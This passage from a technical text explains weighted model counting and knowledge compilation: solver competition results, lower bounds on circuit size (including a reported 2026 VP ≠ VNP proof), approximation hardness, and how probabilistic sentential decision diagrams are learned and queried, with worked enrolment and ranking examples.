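The annual Model Counting Competition gives each solver one hour and 32 GB of memory per formula, and ranks the solvers in each track on 100 formulas that the participants haven't seen. Fichte and Hecher report the following numbers of solved formulas for the weighted track.

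| Year | SharpSAT-TD | D4 | c2d | DPMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90 | 80 | 79 | 46 |
| 2022 | 75 | 66 | 60 | 43 |
| 2023 | 75 | 67 | did not enter | 25 |

The formulas change every year, so the drop after 2021 doesn't mean that the solvers got worse. The organisers also choose hard formulas. For 2022 and 2023, they removed every formula that an older solver, SharpSAT, could count within a minute, and took a fifth of the rest from formulas that nobody had solved in their preliminary tests. Nobody submitted new weighted formulas in these three years, so the organisers generated weights for existing ones. This matters little for compilation, which doesn't depend on the weights.

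DPMC's results show the limits of treewidth as a guide. DPMC works through a tree of variable groups from the leaves to the root, and in 2023 it solved a third as many formulas as SharpSAT-TD. SharpSAT-TD uses the tree only to choose where to branch, and otherwise relies on its cache and on the SAT solver's ability to skip contradictory cases. In the unweighted track, the best known bounds on treewidth for the solved formulas had a median between 56 and 76, depending on the year. If the time doubled with each unit of width, a width of 56 would mean about 7 × 10^16 steps, or more than two years at a billion steps per second, but the solvers finished within an hour.

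Unsolved formulas had higher treewidth bounds, with medians between 172 and 435. Fichte and Hecher warn against inferring a correlation from this, because the bounds come from heuristics and the true treewidths may be lower. The number of variables is an even weaker predictor of whether a formula gets solved. In 2022 the median was 759 variables for solved formulas and 729 for unsolved ones, although the unsolved ones had over three times as many clauses. In 2023 the solvers also counted the models of five formulas with a median of 137,358 variables, and these model counts had around 39,000 digits.

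Progress since then has been steady but modest. Soos and Meel's *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (2025) tests their solver Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas from past competitions, again with a one-hour limit. Ganak2 counted 1,121, or 70 percent, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier solver. It is "probabilistic" in that its cache may, with a small probability, confuse two different remainders and return a wrong count. Like SharpSAT-TD, it answers one query at a time, so these results are only indirect evidence of how many formulas a compiler could handle in an hour.

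Exact compilation can also finish on formulas where approximate methods, which are meant to be easier, do not. Maene and colleagues used D4 without a time limit to compute exact gradients for 274 formulas from the competitions of 2021 to 2023, and gave each approximate method five minutes per gradient. None of the methods that rely on a SAT or optimisation solver finished all the formulas, and none of the solvers they tested fully matched D4. The comparison favours D4 because they chose formulas that exact solvers were known to handle. Still, trying a compiler on a new constraint for an hour takes little time compared with a training run that may need hundreds of thousands of gradients.

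## How large a circuit has to be

When a compiler runs out of time or memory, a better compiler might still succeed. For some constraints, though, researchers have proved that every circuit of a given type must be large. Such a lower bound applies to every possible compiler, however long it runs.

### What treewidth guarantees

A formula with n variables and treewidth w has an SDD whose size is at most proportional to n · 2^w. A compiler that follows the tree of variable groups needs a few gates for each combination of values within a group. Each group has at most w + 1 variables, and so at most 2^(w+1) combinations, and n groups are enough. Doubling the number of variables at a fixed width doubles the bound, and so does increasing the width by just one.

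In the earlier machine example, two neighbouring parts can't both be faulty. If 1,600 parts stand in a row, the treewidth is 1 and a few thousand edges are enough. If they form a 40 × 40 grid, the treewidth is 40 and the bound rises to about 1.8 × 10^15 edges.

A circuit can be far smaller than the treewidth bound. Suppose 100 sensors must all agree, and the formula has a rule for every pair. Every variable then interacts directly with every other, so the treewidth is 99. But only two worlds satisfy the formula, and a circuit with 202 edges can represent them by using an OR gate to join one AND gate for "all true" and another for "all false".

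The grid of parts has no such shortcut. In 2020 Antoine Amarilli, Florent Capelli, Mikaël Monet and Pierre Senellart proved a matching lower bound for formulas made of exclusion rules in which each variable appears in a limited number of rules. Every decomposable circuit for such a formula has size exponential in its treewidth. Each part in the grid appears in at most four rules, so the circuit grows exponentially with the side of the grid, whichever compiler builds it.

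### OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs compared

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is an older and simpler type of circuit. It tests one variable at a time, in the same order on every path, and each test leads to one of two nodes. An OBDD is essentially an SDD whose vtree splits off a single variable at each step, and every SDD is a d-DNNF. The smallest d-DNNF for a formula is therefore never much larger than the smallest SDD, which is never much larger than the smallest OBDD. However, the smallest OBDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD, and the smallest SDD can be exponentially larger than the smallest d-DNNF.

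The function for the first gap has two lists of variables, x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ. Let k be the number of x variables that are true. The function is false when k is 0, and otherwise true exactly when xₖ and yₖ are equal. For example, with x = (0, 1, 1, 0), k is 2 and x₂ is true, so the function is true exactly when y₂ is.

An OBDD for this function has to be large because it can determine k only after reading all the x variables, and the output then depends on one it has already read. When every y variable is true, the function is xₖ, known as the hidden weighted bit. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the hidden weighted bit's OBDD has exponential size in every variable order. Fixing variables never makes an OBDD larger, so the OBDD for the original function is exponential as well.

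An SDD can put the x variables on the left of its vtree and the y variables on the right. It then needs 2n primes:

| Prime | Sub |
|---|---|
| exactly k of the x variables are true, and xₖ is one of them | yₖ |
| exactly k of the x variables are true, and xₖ is not one of them | ¬yₖ |
| no x variable is true | false |

Each prime has a separate subcircuit that tracks only a running count and one value. Each subcircuit needs about n² edges, so the whole SDD grows as n³. In 2016, Simone Bova used functions built on the hidden weighted bit to prove that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs.

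An SDD can be exponentially larger than a d-DNNF because it has to follow the same vtree in every branch. Suppose a dial with three settings determines which sensors in a machine form pairs, and the two sensors in each pair must agree. A d-DNNF branches on the dial and then checks the pairs for that setting, so its size is linear in the number of sensors. An SDD needs one vtree that suits all three pairings. Every vtree has a node with between a third and two thirds of the sensors below it. The pairings can be chosen so that any such division separates a fixed share of the pairs for at least one setting. For that setting, the SDD needs exponentially many gates, for the same reason as with the 20 sensor pairs that a bad vtree split. Paul Beame and Vincent Liew published simple examples of such an exponential gap in 2015.

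### Rankings

For some constraints even d-DNNFs have to be exponentially large, and rankings are the best-understood case. A ranking of n items puts each item in a different position. With a variable x_ij for "item i is in position j", a satisfying world is an n × n table with exactly one true entry in every row and column. Suppose a network outputs these probabilities for three items:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
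|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Item B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Item C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Let each variable have its probability as its weight, and let every negation have weight 1. The weight of a ranking is then the product of three entries. The order A, B, C, for example, has weight 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.144. The six rankings together have weight

0.144 + 0.054 + 0.054 + 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.004 = 0.274,

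which is the probability that the positions are all different if we draw each item's position independently. This WMC is the permanent of the table. (With weights p and 1 − p instead, the count is the product of all the 1 − p terms times the permanent of the ratios p/(1 − p), so it is no easier to compute.)

A circuit can place the items one after another and keep track only of which positions are taken. Items A and B take positions 1 and 2 with total weight 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.33, whichever comes first. For positions 1 and 3 the total is 0.21, and for positions 2 and 3 it is 0.13. Item C then gets the position left over:

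0.6 · 0.33 + 0.3 · 0.21 + 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.274.

The circuit needs nine multiplications, and listing the rankings needs 12. For n items, the circuit has one sum for each set of positions, and a set of k positions requires k products. The total number of multiplications is

Σ_{k=2}^{n} k · C(n, k) = n(2^(n−1) − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k positions.

| Items | Rankings | Multiplications in the circuit | Time at 10^9 multiplications per second |
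|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,110 | 5 microseconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 10,485,740 | 10 milliseconds |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 16 seconds |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10^47 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 6 hours |

The circuit is much smaller than a full enumeration, but its size still roughly doubles with every added item. In 1982 Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved that this growth is unavoidable for circuits made only of additions and multiplications, which need at least n(2^(n−1) − 1) multiplications to compute the permanent. Replacing the literals in a smooth d-DNNF for the ranking constraint with weights gives such a circuit, so the d-DNNF has at least that many edges. Dropping smoothness saves at most a factor of about n², the number of variables, which is small next to 2^n.

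The circuit must be exponentially large because, without subtraction, it can't remove an unwanted product once it has added it. Suppose a gate covers two ways of placing some items, one in positions 1 and 2 and the other in positions 1 and 3. The gates above multiply both by the same placements of the remaining items. A placement that completes the first uses position 3, so combining it with the second would use position 3 twice, and that product would stay in the total. Each gate must therefore place one fixed set of k items in one fixed set of k positions, so it can take part in at most k! · (n − k)! of the n! rankings. Every ranking depends on some gate that places between a third and two thirds of the items. With 20 items, such a gate takes part in at most 1/77,520 of the rankings, so the circuit needs at least 77,520 such gates. Jerrum and Snir reach their exact count with a much more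 careful version of this argument.

They also showed that the circuit must still be exponentially large when a maximum replaces addition, to find the weight of the most probable ranking. Yet the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assigning workers to jobs, finds that ranking in about n³ steps. Its next step depends on comparisons between numbers, while a circuit performs the same operations whatever the weights are. So a constraint can lack a small circuit even when a particular query about it is easy.

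### What subtraction can save

The weighted count can itself be much easier to compute than the circuit's size suggests. Suppose we have to choose links in a computer network so that every machine is connected to every other without loops. Such a choice is a spanning tree. With three machines and three possible links of weights a, b and c, any two links form a spanning tree, so the WMC is ab + ac + bc (again with weight 1 on negations). A theorem that goes back to Gustav Kirchhoff in 1847 gives this sum as a determinant, in this case

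(a + c)(a + b) − a² = ab + ac + bc.

The subtraction removes the unwanted a² from the first product. Twenty machines with a possible link between every pair have 20^18 spanning trees, about 2.6 × 10^23, but a computer needs only a few thousand operations to calculate the determinant. In 2014 James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi proved that every decomposable and smooth probabilistic circuit for the uniform distribution over such trees has a size exponential in the number of machines. A compiler that produces d-DNNFs would therefore fail on a large network, even though a programmer could easily compute the loss using the determinant.

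Subtraction might help with rankings, as it does with spanning trees. The determinant of a table is the same sum as the permanent, except that half of the products have a minus sign, and computing it takes about n³ operations. Herbert Ryser's 1963 formula for the permanent uses subtraction but still runs through all 2^n sets of positions. The question was whether a better use of subtraction would need far fewer steps.

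### VP ≠ VNP

A circuit of polynomial size is not enough. Anthropic published a proof of this on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published another later the same day, both formalized in Lean. The theorem concerns algebraic circuits, which may add, subtract and multiply their inputs and any constants in any order, may reuse intermediate results, and don't have to be decomposable or deterministic.

VP is the class of polynomials that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided that the degree and the number of variables are polynomial as well. VNP contains sums of such a polynomial over all 2^m settings of m extra variables to 0 or 1. Weighted model counting fits this definition exactly:

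WMC(φ; w) = Σ_{e ∈ {0,1}^n} Π_C C(e) · Π_i [eᵢ · w(xᵢ) + (1 − eᵢ) · w(¬xᵢ)]

Here C runs over the clauses, and C(e) is a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, such as 1 − A · (1 − P) for ¬A ∨ P. Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is complete for VNP, so a polynomial-size circuit for the permanent would give one for the weighted count of every CNF formula.

Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent of an n × n table is 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) gates, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's is 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)). Both grow faster than any polynomial, so no new type of circuit can make every weighted count compact as long as a query consists of arithmetic on the weights. Allowing division wouldn't change this, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from a circuit with only a polynomial increase in size.

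The proof relies less on geometry than many researchers had expected. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that Anthropic's argument uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, Strassen's theory for comparing multidimensional tables of numbers. The argument has two cases, one based on the rank of a matrix and the other on diagonalization, a classic method that constructs an object different from everything on a given list. It makes almost no use of algebraic geometry, the basis of the main research programme for this question. Aaronson finds the two companies' techniques similar and suggests that diagonalization lets them avoid one of the known barriers to proofs of this kind.

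In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), Zhou obtains the separation from polynomials whose terms take one variable from each of k blocks. If each block has n variables, the hardest of these polynomials need circuits of size about n^γ. The exponent γ grows at least in proportion to √k, so no fixed power of n is enough for every k.

The bounds are still far below the size of the best known circuits, which have about 2^n gates. Anthropic's bound is n to a power that grows as the cube root of log n. If the hidden constant were 1, this would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 134 million rows, and for 20 items it would be about 130 gates, fewer than the 400 entries in the table. Zhou cites a stronger bound, 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²), but this too is far below 2^n. To find how large a d-DNNF for 20 items must be, one still has to use Jerrum and Snir's 1982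 result.

Even so, the new bounds are a large step. In August 2026 OpenAI had proved that circuits without division need at least on the order of n² log log n gates, barely more than the n² entries in their input. An exponential lower bound for unrestricted circuits still requires an assumption. *Exponential lower bound via exponential sums* (Bhattacharjee, Bläser and colleagues, 2026) derives one for a VNP-type sum from the τ-conjecture, which limits how many integer zeros a polynomial with a small circuit can have.

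VP ≠ VNP also doesn't establish how long a computer needs for a weighted count. Unlike an algebraic circuit, a program can compare weights, branch, or work on individual digits. Fortnow points out that the theorem doesn't imply even the closest statement about ordinary AND-OR-NOT circuits. Nor does it rule out fast approximation, since Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda's algorithm for counting matchings approximates the permanent of any table of non-negative numbers in polynomial time.

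### Rectangles and communication

The argument about rankings and gates applies to any decomposable circuit and any constraint. In 2016 Bova, Capelli, Stefan Mengel and Friedrich Slivovsky connected it to communication complexity, the study of how much two people must tell each other to compute something when each knows only part of the input.

Proofs that a circuit must be large mainly use rectangles. A rectangle is a set of worlds made by splitting the variables into two groups, listing allowed settings for each group, and combining every setting on one list with every setting on the other. It is balanced if each group has at least a third of the variables. The worlds that a decomposable circuit accepts through one gate form a rectangle, because the variables below the gate and those outside it can vary independently. Following the input with more variables at each AND gate down from the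 root always leads to a gate whose rectangle is balanced. A circuit with s gates therefore covers all satisfying worlds with at most s balanced rectangles, which don't overlap if the circuit is deterministic. So if covering the satisfying worlds takes many balanced rectangles, the circuit must be large.

Suppose, for example, that an exclusion rule forbids faults a and b from occurring together, and a rectangle separates them by putting a in one group and b in the other. If one of its worlds contains a and another contains b, then the rectangle also contains a world with both, which breaks the rule. So either no world in the rectangle contains a, or none contains b. Each separated rule reduces the share of satisfying worlds that one rectangle can cover, and rules that are far enough apart reduce it independently. Some networks of rules are so well connected that every balanced split separates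 a number of rules proportional to n, even though each fault appears in only a few rules. The circuit then needs 2^(cn) gates for some constant c > 0. The same four researchers had proved this in 2014 for all DNNFs, which are decomposable but not necessarily deterministic circuits.

Rectangles also show how much larger determinism can make a circuit. The standard example, named after Martin Sauerhoff, is a function of an n × n grid of true-or-false values. Call a row or column "good" if the number of true values in it is divisible by 3. The function is true if the number of good rows or the number of good columns is odd.

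A small circuit can check the rows by reading the grid row by row and keeping only the current count modulo 3 and whether the number of good rows so far is odd or even. That makes six possible states per cell, so the circuit's size is proportional to n². The same works for columns, and joining the two circuits with an OR gate gives a small DNNF. But the OR gate isn't deterministic, because many grids satisfy both conditions. To make it deterministic, the circuit would have to check the columns only for grids where the row condition fails, but the two checks read the grid in different orders. Bova and colleagues proved that every d-DNNF for this function has size 2^Ω(n). Until then, the gap between DNNFs and d-DNNFs was known only under the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse.

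### Small circuits that are almost right

A circuit that only has to be approximately correct might be smaller. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) studies whether allowing approximation avoids exponential circuit sizes. It measures error mainly by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of worlds.

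Their first result is that finding a good approximation is NP-hard for any type of model that computes marginals quickly, even if the allowed distance is anything up to 1/4. The proof turns a formula φ over variables X₁ to Xₙ into a slightly larger one with an extra variable Y:

(Y ∧ φ) ∨ (¬Y ∧ X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₙ)

Exactly one satisfying world of this formula has Y false. Under the uniform distribution over satisfying worlds, Y therefore has probability 0 if φ is unsatisfiable, and probability k/(k + 1), which is at least 1/2, if φ has k ≥ 1 satisfying worlds. An approximation within distance 1/4 of this distribution has to give Y a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so computing that one marginal would decide whether φ is satisfiable.

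The result also covers other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training usually minimizes. A divergence below 1/8 guarantees a total variation distance below 1/4, so achieving a divergence that low is also NP-hard.

Leland and Choi conclude that circuits of polynomial size can't approximate every distribution unless P = NP. The reduction supports only the narrower claim that no fast program finds a good approximation for every formula, since a small circuit could exist and still be hard to find.

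Their second result is about size and needs no assumption. Replacing the OR gates with sums and the AND gates with products turns the small DNNF for Sauerhoff's function into a decomposable probabilistic circuit whose size is proportional to n². Any decomposable circuit that is also deterministic and comes within a distance of about 1/16 of this one has size 2^Ω(n). So even when a moderate error is allowed, requiring determinism can make a circuit exponentially larger, and a probabilistic circuit needs determinism for finding the most probable world.

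An approximation that is close in total variation distance can still be useless for training, because the loss depends on relative error. Leland and Choi prove that a small total variation distance does not bound the relative error, although a small relative error on every marginal does guarantee a small distance.

### Limits on size and limits on time

The lower bounds for rankings, exclusion rules and Sauerhoff's function are theorems about the number of gates and would hold even if P = NP. Limits on running time depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

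The autumn's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that such assumptions can be false. Many papers had used the hypothesis to argue that no program could count in time 2^o(w), up to a polynomial factor, on all formulas of treewidth w. Szeider points out that a valid refutation makes the premise of every such bound false. The refutation does not affect the proven bounds on circuit size.

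Limits on circuit size are now known to differ from limits on counting time. For exclusion rules on the well-connected networks, every decomposable circuit has at least 2^(cn) gates, but an algorithm by Anthropic counts the satisfying worlds of the same formulas in 2^(o(n)) steps. For large enough n, counting from scratch is therefore faster than a single pass through any decomposable circuit, even one already compiled. The algorithm is useless at practical sizes, so it does not replace compilation there.

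Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, some constraints have no compact form, whether a circuit or not, that answers weighted queries quickly, however long the compiler runs. Twenty variables, for example, allow 9,120 different clauses with three distinct variables each. Writing each clause c as ¬s ∨ c, with its own switch s, makes it apply only when the switch is on. A single compiled version of all these rules together could then answer questions about every 3-CNF formula over the 20 variables, because weights of 0 and 1 on the switches select the clauses. If the compiled version always had polynomial size and answered queries in polynomial time, one stored table of polynomial size for each number of variables would be enough to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

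## Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams

When a constraint does have a small SDD, the same circuit can store how likely each permitted world is. In the examples so far, each variable had its own weight, so the courses depended on each other only through the rules. Real students also have preferences, and most of those who take Probability may go on to AI even though no rule requires it. A probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), which Kisa and colleagues introduced in 2014, represents such patterns, learned from data, and gives every forbidden world probability zero. A Bayesian network can encode the rules as zeros in its tables, but it then usually needs so many connections that inference becomes intractable.

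### From rules to a distribution

In an SDD, each branch of a decision node pairs a prime pᵢ with a sub sᵢ. A PSDD adds a probability θᵢ to each branch. These probabilities sum to 1, and a branch gets 0 if its sub sᵢ is "false". A leaf that leaves a variable open gets a probability for that variable. If x assigns values to the variables on the left of the vtree and y to those on the right, the node's distribution is

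Pr(x, y) = θᵢ · Pr_pᵢ(x) · Pr_sᵢ(y),

where pᵢ is the one prime that is true in x.

Kisa and colleagues give enrolment data for 100 students who follow the course rules. Their vtree has Logic and Knowledge Representation on the left, and Probability and AI on the right. The diagram's top node has three branches.

| Prime | Branch probability | Sub |
|---|---|---|
| ¬L ∧ ¬K | 0.6 | P, with A at 0.9 |
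| ¬L ∧ K | 0.1 | P ∧ A |
| L, with K at 0.8 | 0.3 | ¬P ∧ ¬A (0.6), or P with A at 0.25 (0.4) |

The numbers in the diagram are shares of students. Of the 100 students, 60 took neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation, 10 took Knowledge Representation without Logic, and 30 took Logic. Of those 30, 24 took Knowledge Representation and 12 took Probability, and three of the 12 also took AI. The probability of an enrolment is the product of the numbers along its path.

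| Courses taken | Product | Probability | Students (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 · 0.1 | 6.0% | 6 |
| P, A | 0.6 · 0.9 | 54.0% | 54 |
| K, P, A | 0.1 | 10.0% | 10 |
| L | 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.6 | 3.6% | 5 |
| L, P | 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.4 · 0.75 | 1.8% | 1 |
| L, P, A | 0.3 · 0.2 · 0.4 · 0.25 | 0.6% | 0 |
| L, K | 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.6 | 14.4% | 13 |
| L, K, P | 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.4 · 0.75 | 7.2% | 8 |
| L, K, P, A | 0.3 · 0.8 · 0.4 · 0.25 | 2.4% | 3 |

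The PSDD assigns a probability of 0.6 percent to taking Logic, Probability and AI without Knowledge Representation, although no student in the data did so. The Logic branch has a single sub for everyone who takes Logic, so within that branch Knowledge Representation is independent of the other two courses. A fifth of the Logic students skipped Knowledge Representation and a tenth took both Probability and AI, so the combination gets a fiftieth of the branch's 30 percent. The courses may be dependent, since five of the six Logic students who skipped Knowledge Representation also skipped Probability, compared with 13 of the 24 who took Knowledge Representation. But six students are too few to tell this difference apart from chance.

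The independence holds only for students who take Logic, since anyone who takes Knowledge Representation without Logic must take AI. The graph of a Bayesian network can't represent this, because any independence it represents given a variable must hold for every value of that variable.

Forbidden enrolments get a probability of exactly zero, whatever the data. The Logic branch, for instance, combines ¬P only with ¬A, so no path represents a student who takes Logic and AI without Probability.

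### Learning by counting

Maximum-likelihood learning looks for the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability. Every student's enrolment takes exactly one branch at the top node, so that node contributes the factor

θ₁⁶⁰ · θ₂¹⁰ · θ₃³⁰

to the probability of the whole dataset. These three parameters appear nowhere else, and their only restriction is that they sum to 1. The program can therefore choose them without considering the rest of the circuit. The logarithm of the factor is 60 ln θ₁ + 10 ln θ₂ + 30 ln θ₃, with slopes 60/θ₁, 10/θ₂ and 30/θ₃. At the maximum the slopes are equal, since otherwise moving a little probability from one branch to another would increase the total. The parameters are then proportional to the counts, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

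The same argument applies at every node. If N counts students and γ is the condition for reaching the node, then

θᵢ = N(pᵢ ∧ γ) / N(γ).

Kisa and colleagues prove that these ratios are the only parameters that maximize the likelihood. Computing them takes one pass over the data, with time linear in the size of the PSDD for each distinct example. Determinism makes this possible. In a probabilistic circuit whose branches overlap, the program would have to estimate which branch produced each example, usually by repeated approximation.

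If none of the 12 students with Logic and Probability had taken AI, the ratio would be 0, and two legal enrolments would get probability 0. Kisa and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding a small, equal count to every permitted world, so that the added counts total one example. For the course rules, this would add a ninth of a student to each of the nine legal enrolments.

### Queries, products and sums

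A PSDD answers a query in one pass from the leaves to the root. To find the probability that a student takes AI, the program sets every ¬A to 0. The three subs then have the values 0.9, 1 and 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1, and the root evaluates to

0.6 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.67.

A second pass, from the root down, calculates how much probability reaches each leaf, which gives the probability of every other course among these students. The open leaf for K in the Logic branch receives 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.03 and contributes 0.8 · 0.03 = 0.024. The branch ¬L ∧ K contributes 0.1. AI students therefore take Knowledge Representation with probability 0.124/0.67 ≈ 0.19.

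We can also use the PSDD to answer the department's question about how students meet the prerequisite for Knowledge Representation. Among those who take the course, 0.24/0.34 ≈ 71 percent have taken Logic and 0.124/0.34 ≈ 36 percent have taken AI. The two percentages were nearly equal with the network's independent weights.

Two PSDDs with the same vtree can also be multiplied. Suppose the network's outputs for one student, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, form a second PSDD in which all four courses are independent. Multiplying the two combines the department's overall pattern with the evidence about this student.

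| Prime | Enrolment PSDD | Network, left variables | Both, right variables | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬L ∧ ¬K | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0960 |
| ¬L ∧ K | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| L | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.0106 |

The 0.16 in the last row also includes the enrolment PSDD's probabilities for K. The products sum to about 0.111. Dividing each product by this total gives the new branch probabilities, 0.868, 0.036 and 0.096.

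In general, the program pairs the branches as it would to conjoin two SDDs, so the size of the result is at most proportional to the product of the two input sizes. Yujia Shen, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche published this polynomial-time multiplication algorithm in 2016.

The same paper showed that PSDDs have no polynomial-time operation for summing out variables. Summing out means building a new PSDD for the distribution over the remaining variables, which is much harder than calculating a single marginal probability. If we remove K from the enrolment PSDD, the primes ¬L ∧ ¬K and ¬L ∧ K both become ¬L, so the program has to merge their branches. Here that's easy. The merged branch has probability 0.7, Probability is certain, and AI has probability 0.64/0.7 ≈ 0.91. In a larger circuit, the merged branch is a sum of two products,

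θ₁ · P₁(x) · Q₁(y) + θ₂ · P₂(x) · Q₂(y).

The ratio between the two terms can differ for every x, and then the distribution over y differs too. In the worst case every x needs its own prime, and the number of possible x doubles with each added variable on the left.

### Choosing the vtree and the branches

For any distribution and any vtree, there is exactly one compressed PSDD. In a compressed PSDD, the subs of a node's branches all represent different distributions. Learning a structure therefore means choosing a vtree and deciding which dependencies are worth the extra gates.

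Early applications used the vtree from the SDD compiler, which favors a small logical circuit and doesn't use the data. In *Learning the Structure of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2017), Liang, Bekker and Van den Broeck keep strongly dependent variables close together in the vtree. They measure dependence by mutual information, which is zero for independent variables and is higher the more one variable helps predict the other. On a dataset of plants, pairing variables from the bottom up gave smaller and more accurate PSDDs than dividing them from the top down, and both methods beat a random vtree.

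Their algorithm, LearnPSDD, then adds branches in two ways. A split divides one branch into several. For example, splitting the Logic branch of the enrolment PSDD on K gives separate parameters to the six students without Knowledge Representation and the 24 with it. Without the extra counts, the PSDD would match the data exactly and give the missing enrolment a probability of 0 percent. The split raises the number of free parameters from six to eight, the most that any distribution over nine worlds can need. A clone copies a node that several parents share, so the parents no longer have to use the same parameters. Neither operation changes which worlds are possible. At each step, LearnPSDD picks the change with the largest gain in log-likelihood per unit of added size.

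The search takes far longer than counting. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours per dataset on servers with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory. On 20 standard datasets with 16 to 1,556 variables and no logical constraints, the learned PSDDs had between 3,170 and 15,197 parameters. They matched or beat a similar search for less restricted circuits on only five datasets. Ensembles of many PSDDs matched or beat the best published result on six.

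PSDDs did much better with constraints. Two further datasets, on census records and forest cover, have variables that can take more than two values, which the authors encoded as 125 and 84 true-or-false variables respectively. The constraint was that each original variable has exactly one value. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test example, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Five hours of structure search, no constraint | Constraint, parameters only | Constraint and five hours of search |
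|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | −18.41 | −14.14 | −12.86 |
| CovType (forest cover) | −14.39 | −8.81 | −7.32 |

On the census data, compiling this simple rule and counting gave a typical test example about 70 times the probability that five hours of search without the rule gave it. Searching after that multiplied the probability by another 3.6.

An earlier experiment by Kisa and colleagues showed even larger gains, but it is weaker evidence because their constraint permitted exactly the examples that occurred in the training or test data. The constraint therefore contained information about the test set.

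If nobody has written down the rules, a program can try to infer them from the data. *Structural Learning of Probabilistic Sentential Decision Diagrams under Partial Closed-World Assumption* (Antonucci, Facchini and Mattei, 2021) does this by grouping similar records and using the groups to determine the branches. The method still needs a vtree as input. On the plants dataset, its circuits were more than ten times as large as those of Strudel, another structure learner. The evaluation excluded the test records that violated the inferred rules.

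### Rankings

A PSDD for a constraint can't be small if every SDD for the constraint is large. For example, circuits for rankings have to grow exponentially with the number of items.

If the circuit places the items one at a time, it has a decision node for each set of positions that can still be free. A node with k free positions has k branches and k − 1 free parameters, since the probabilities sum to 1. For n items the total is

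Σ_{k=1}^{n} C(n, k) · (k − 1) = (n − 2) · 2^(n−1) + 1,

or 4,097 parameters for ten items. Darwiche, Choi and Van den Broeck, in *Knowledge Compilation and Machine Learning*, report exactly this number for a PSDD that they trained on 3,500 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. A table of all the rankings would have 3,628,799 free parameters. The saving again comes from an independence assumption: where the next item goes depends on which positions are taken, but not on which item took which.

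The trained PSDD can be used to compute both the most probable ranking of foods by taste and each food's average position. Fatty tuna is first in both. Sea urchin is second in the most probable ranking but only sixth by average position, which would fit a food that people either love or hate.

The method also works for other orderings. Choi, Tavabi and Darwiche (2016), in *Structured Features in Naive Bayes Classification*, use a PSDD for a single attribute whose values are all n! orderings of n items. A game of noughts and crosses, for example, can be encoded as an ordering of the nine squares. Butz, Santoscoy-Rivero and Lewis (2026), in *Paths Not Taken*, note that a standard classifier needs 362,879 parameters for this attribute and a PSDD only 1,793, and they list PSDD sizes for longer rankings.

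| Items | Variables | Possible rankings | PSDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 | 362,880 | 3,405 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,628,800 | 6,230 |
| 11 | 121 | 39,916,800 | 11,660 |
| 12 | 144 | 479,001,600 | 22,258 |
| 16 | 256 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 331,430 |

Each added item nearly doubles the number of nodes. At that rate, 20 items would need about five million nodes and 30 items about five billion.

Coarser rankings avoid the problem. Darwiche and colleagues sorted the 64 most frequently rated films in the MovieLens dataset into four tiers of fixed size. The circuit only has to represent how many places are left in each tier, so 18,711 parameters are enough. A full ranking of 64 films would need about 6 × 10^20 parameters by the formula above.

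In MovieLens, users rate films individually and skip most of them, so nobody provides a complete ordering. In *Tractable Learning for Structured Probability Spaces* (2015), Choi, Van den Broeck and Darwiche developed a way to learn PSDDs from incomplete data. An example can be a partial statement, such as that a user prefers tuna to squid. The program uses the current PSDD to estimate the probability of each completion of the statement, weights the completions by these probabilities, updates the parameters from the weighted counts, and repeats.

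They also showed how to compute the probability of any logical formula whose SDD has the same vtree as the PSDD. In a demonstration where *The Empire Strikes Back* was ranked first, the PSDD suggested another Star Wars film for second. When a rule excluded other Star Wars films from the top five and required at least one comedy, it suggested *American Beauty*.

### Routes on maps

For routes, each road segment gets a variable that is true if the route uses it. The constraint permits only connected paths that never visit a junction twice. According to *Tractability in Structured Probability Spaces* (Choi, Shen and Darwiche, 2017), one earlier paper reported results for grids of at most 8 × 8 junctions. Another compiled maps of up to 100 junctions and 140 roads, but only for a single start and destination.

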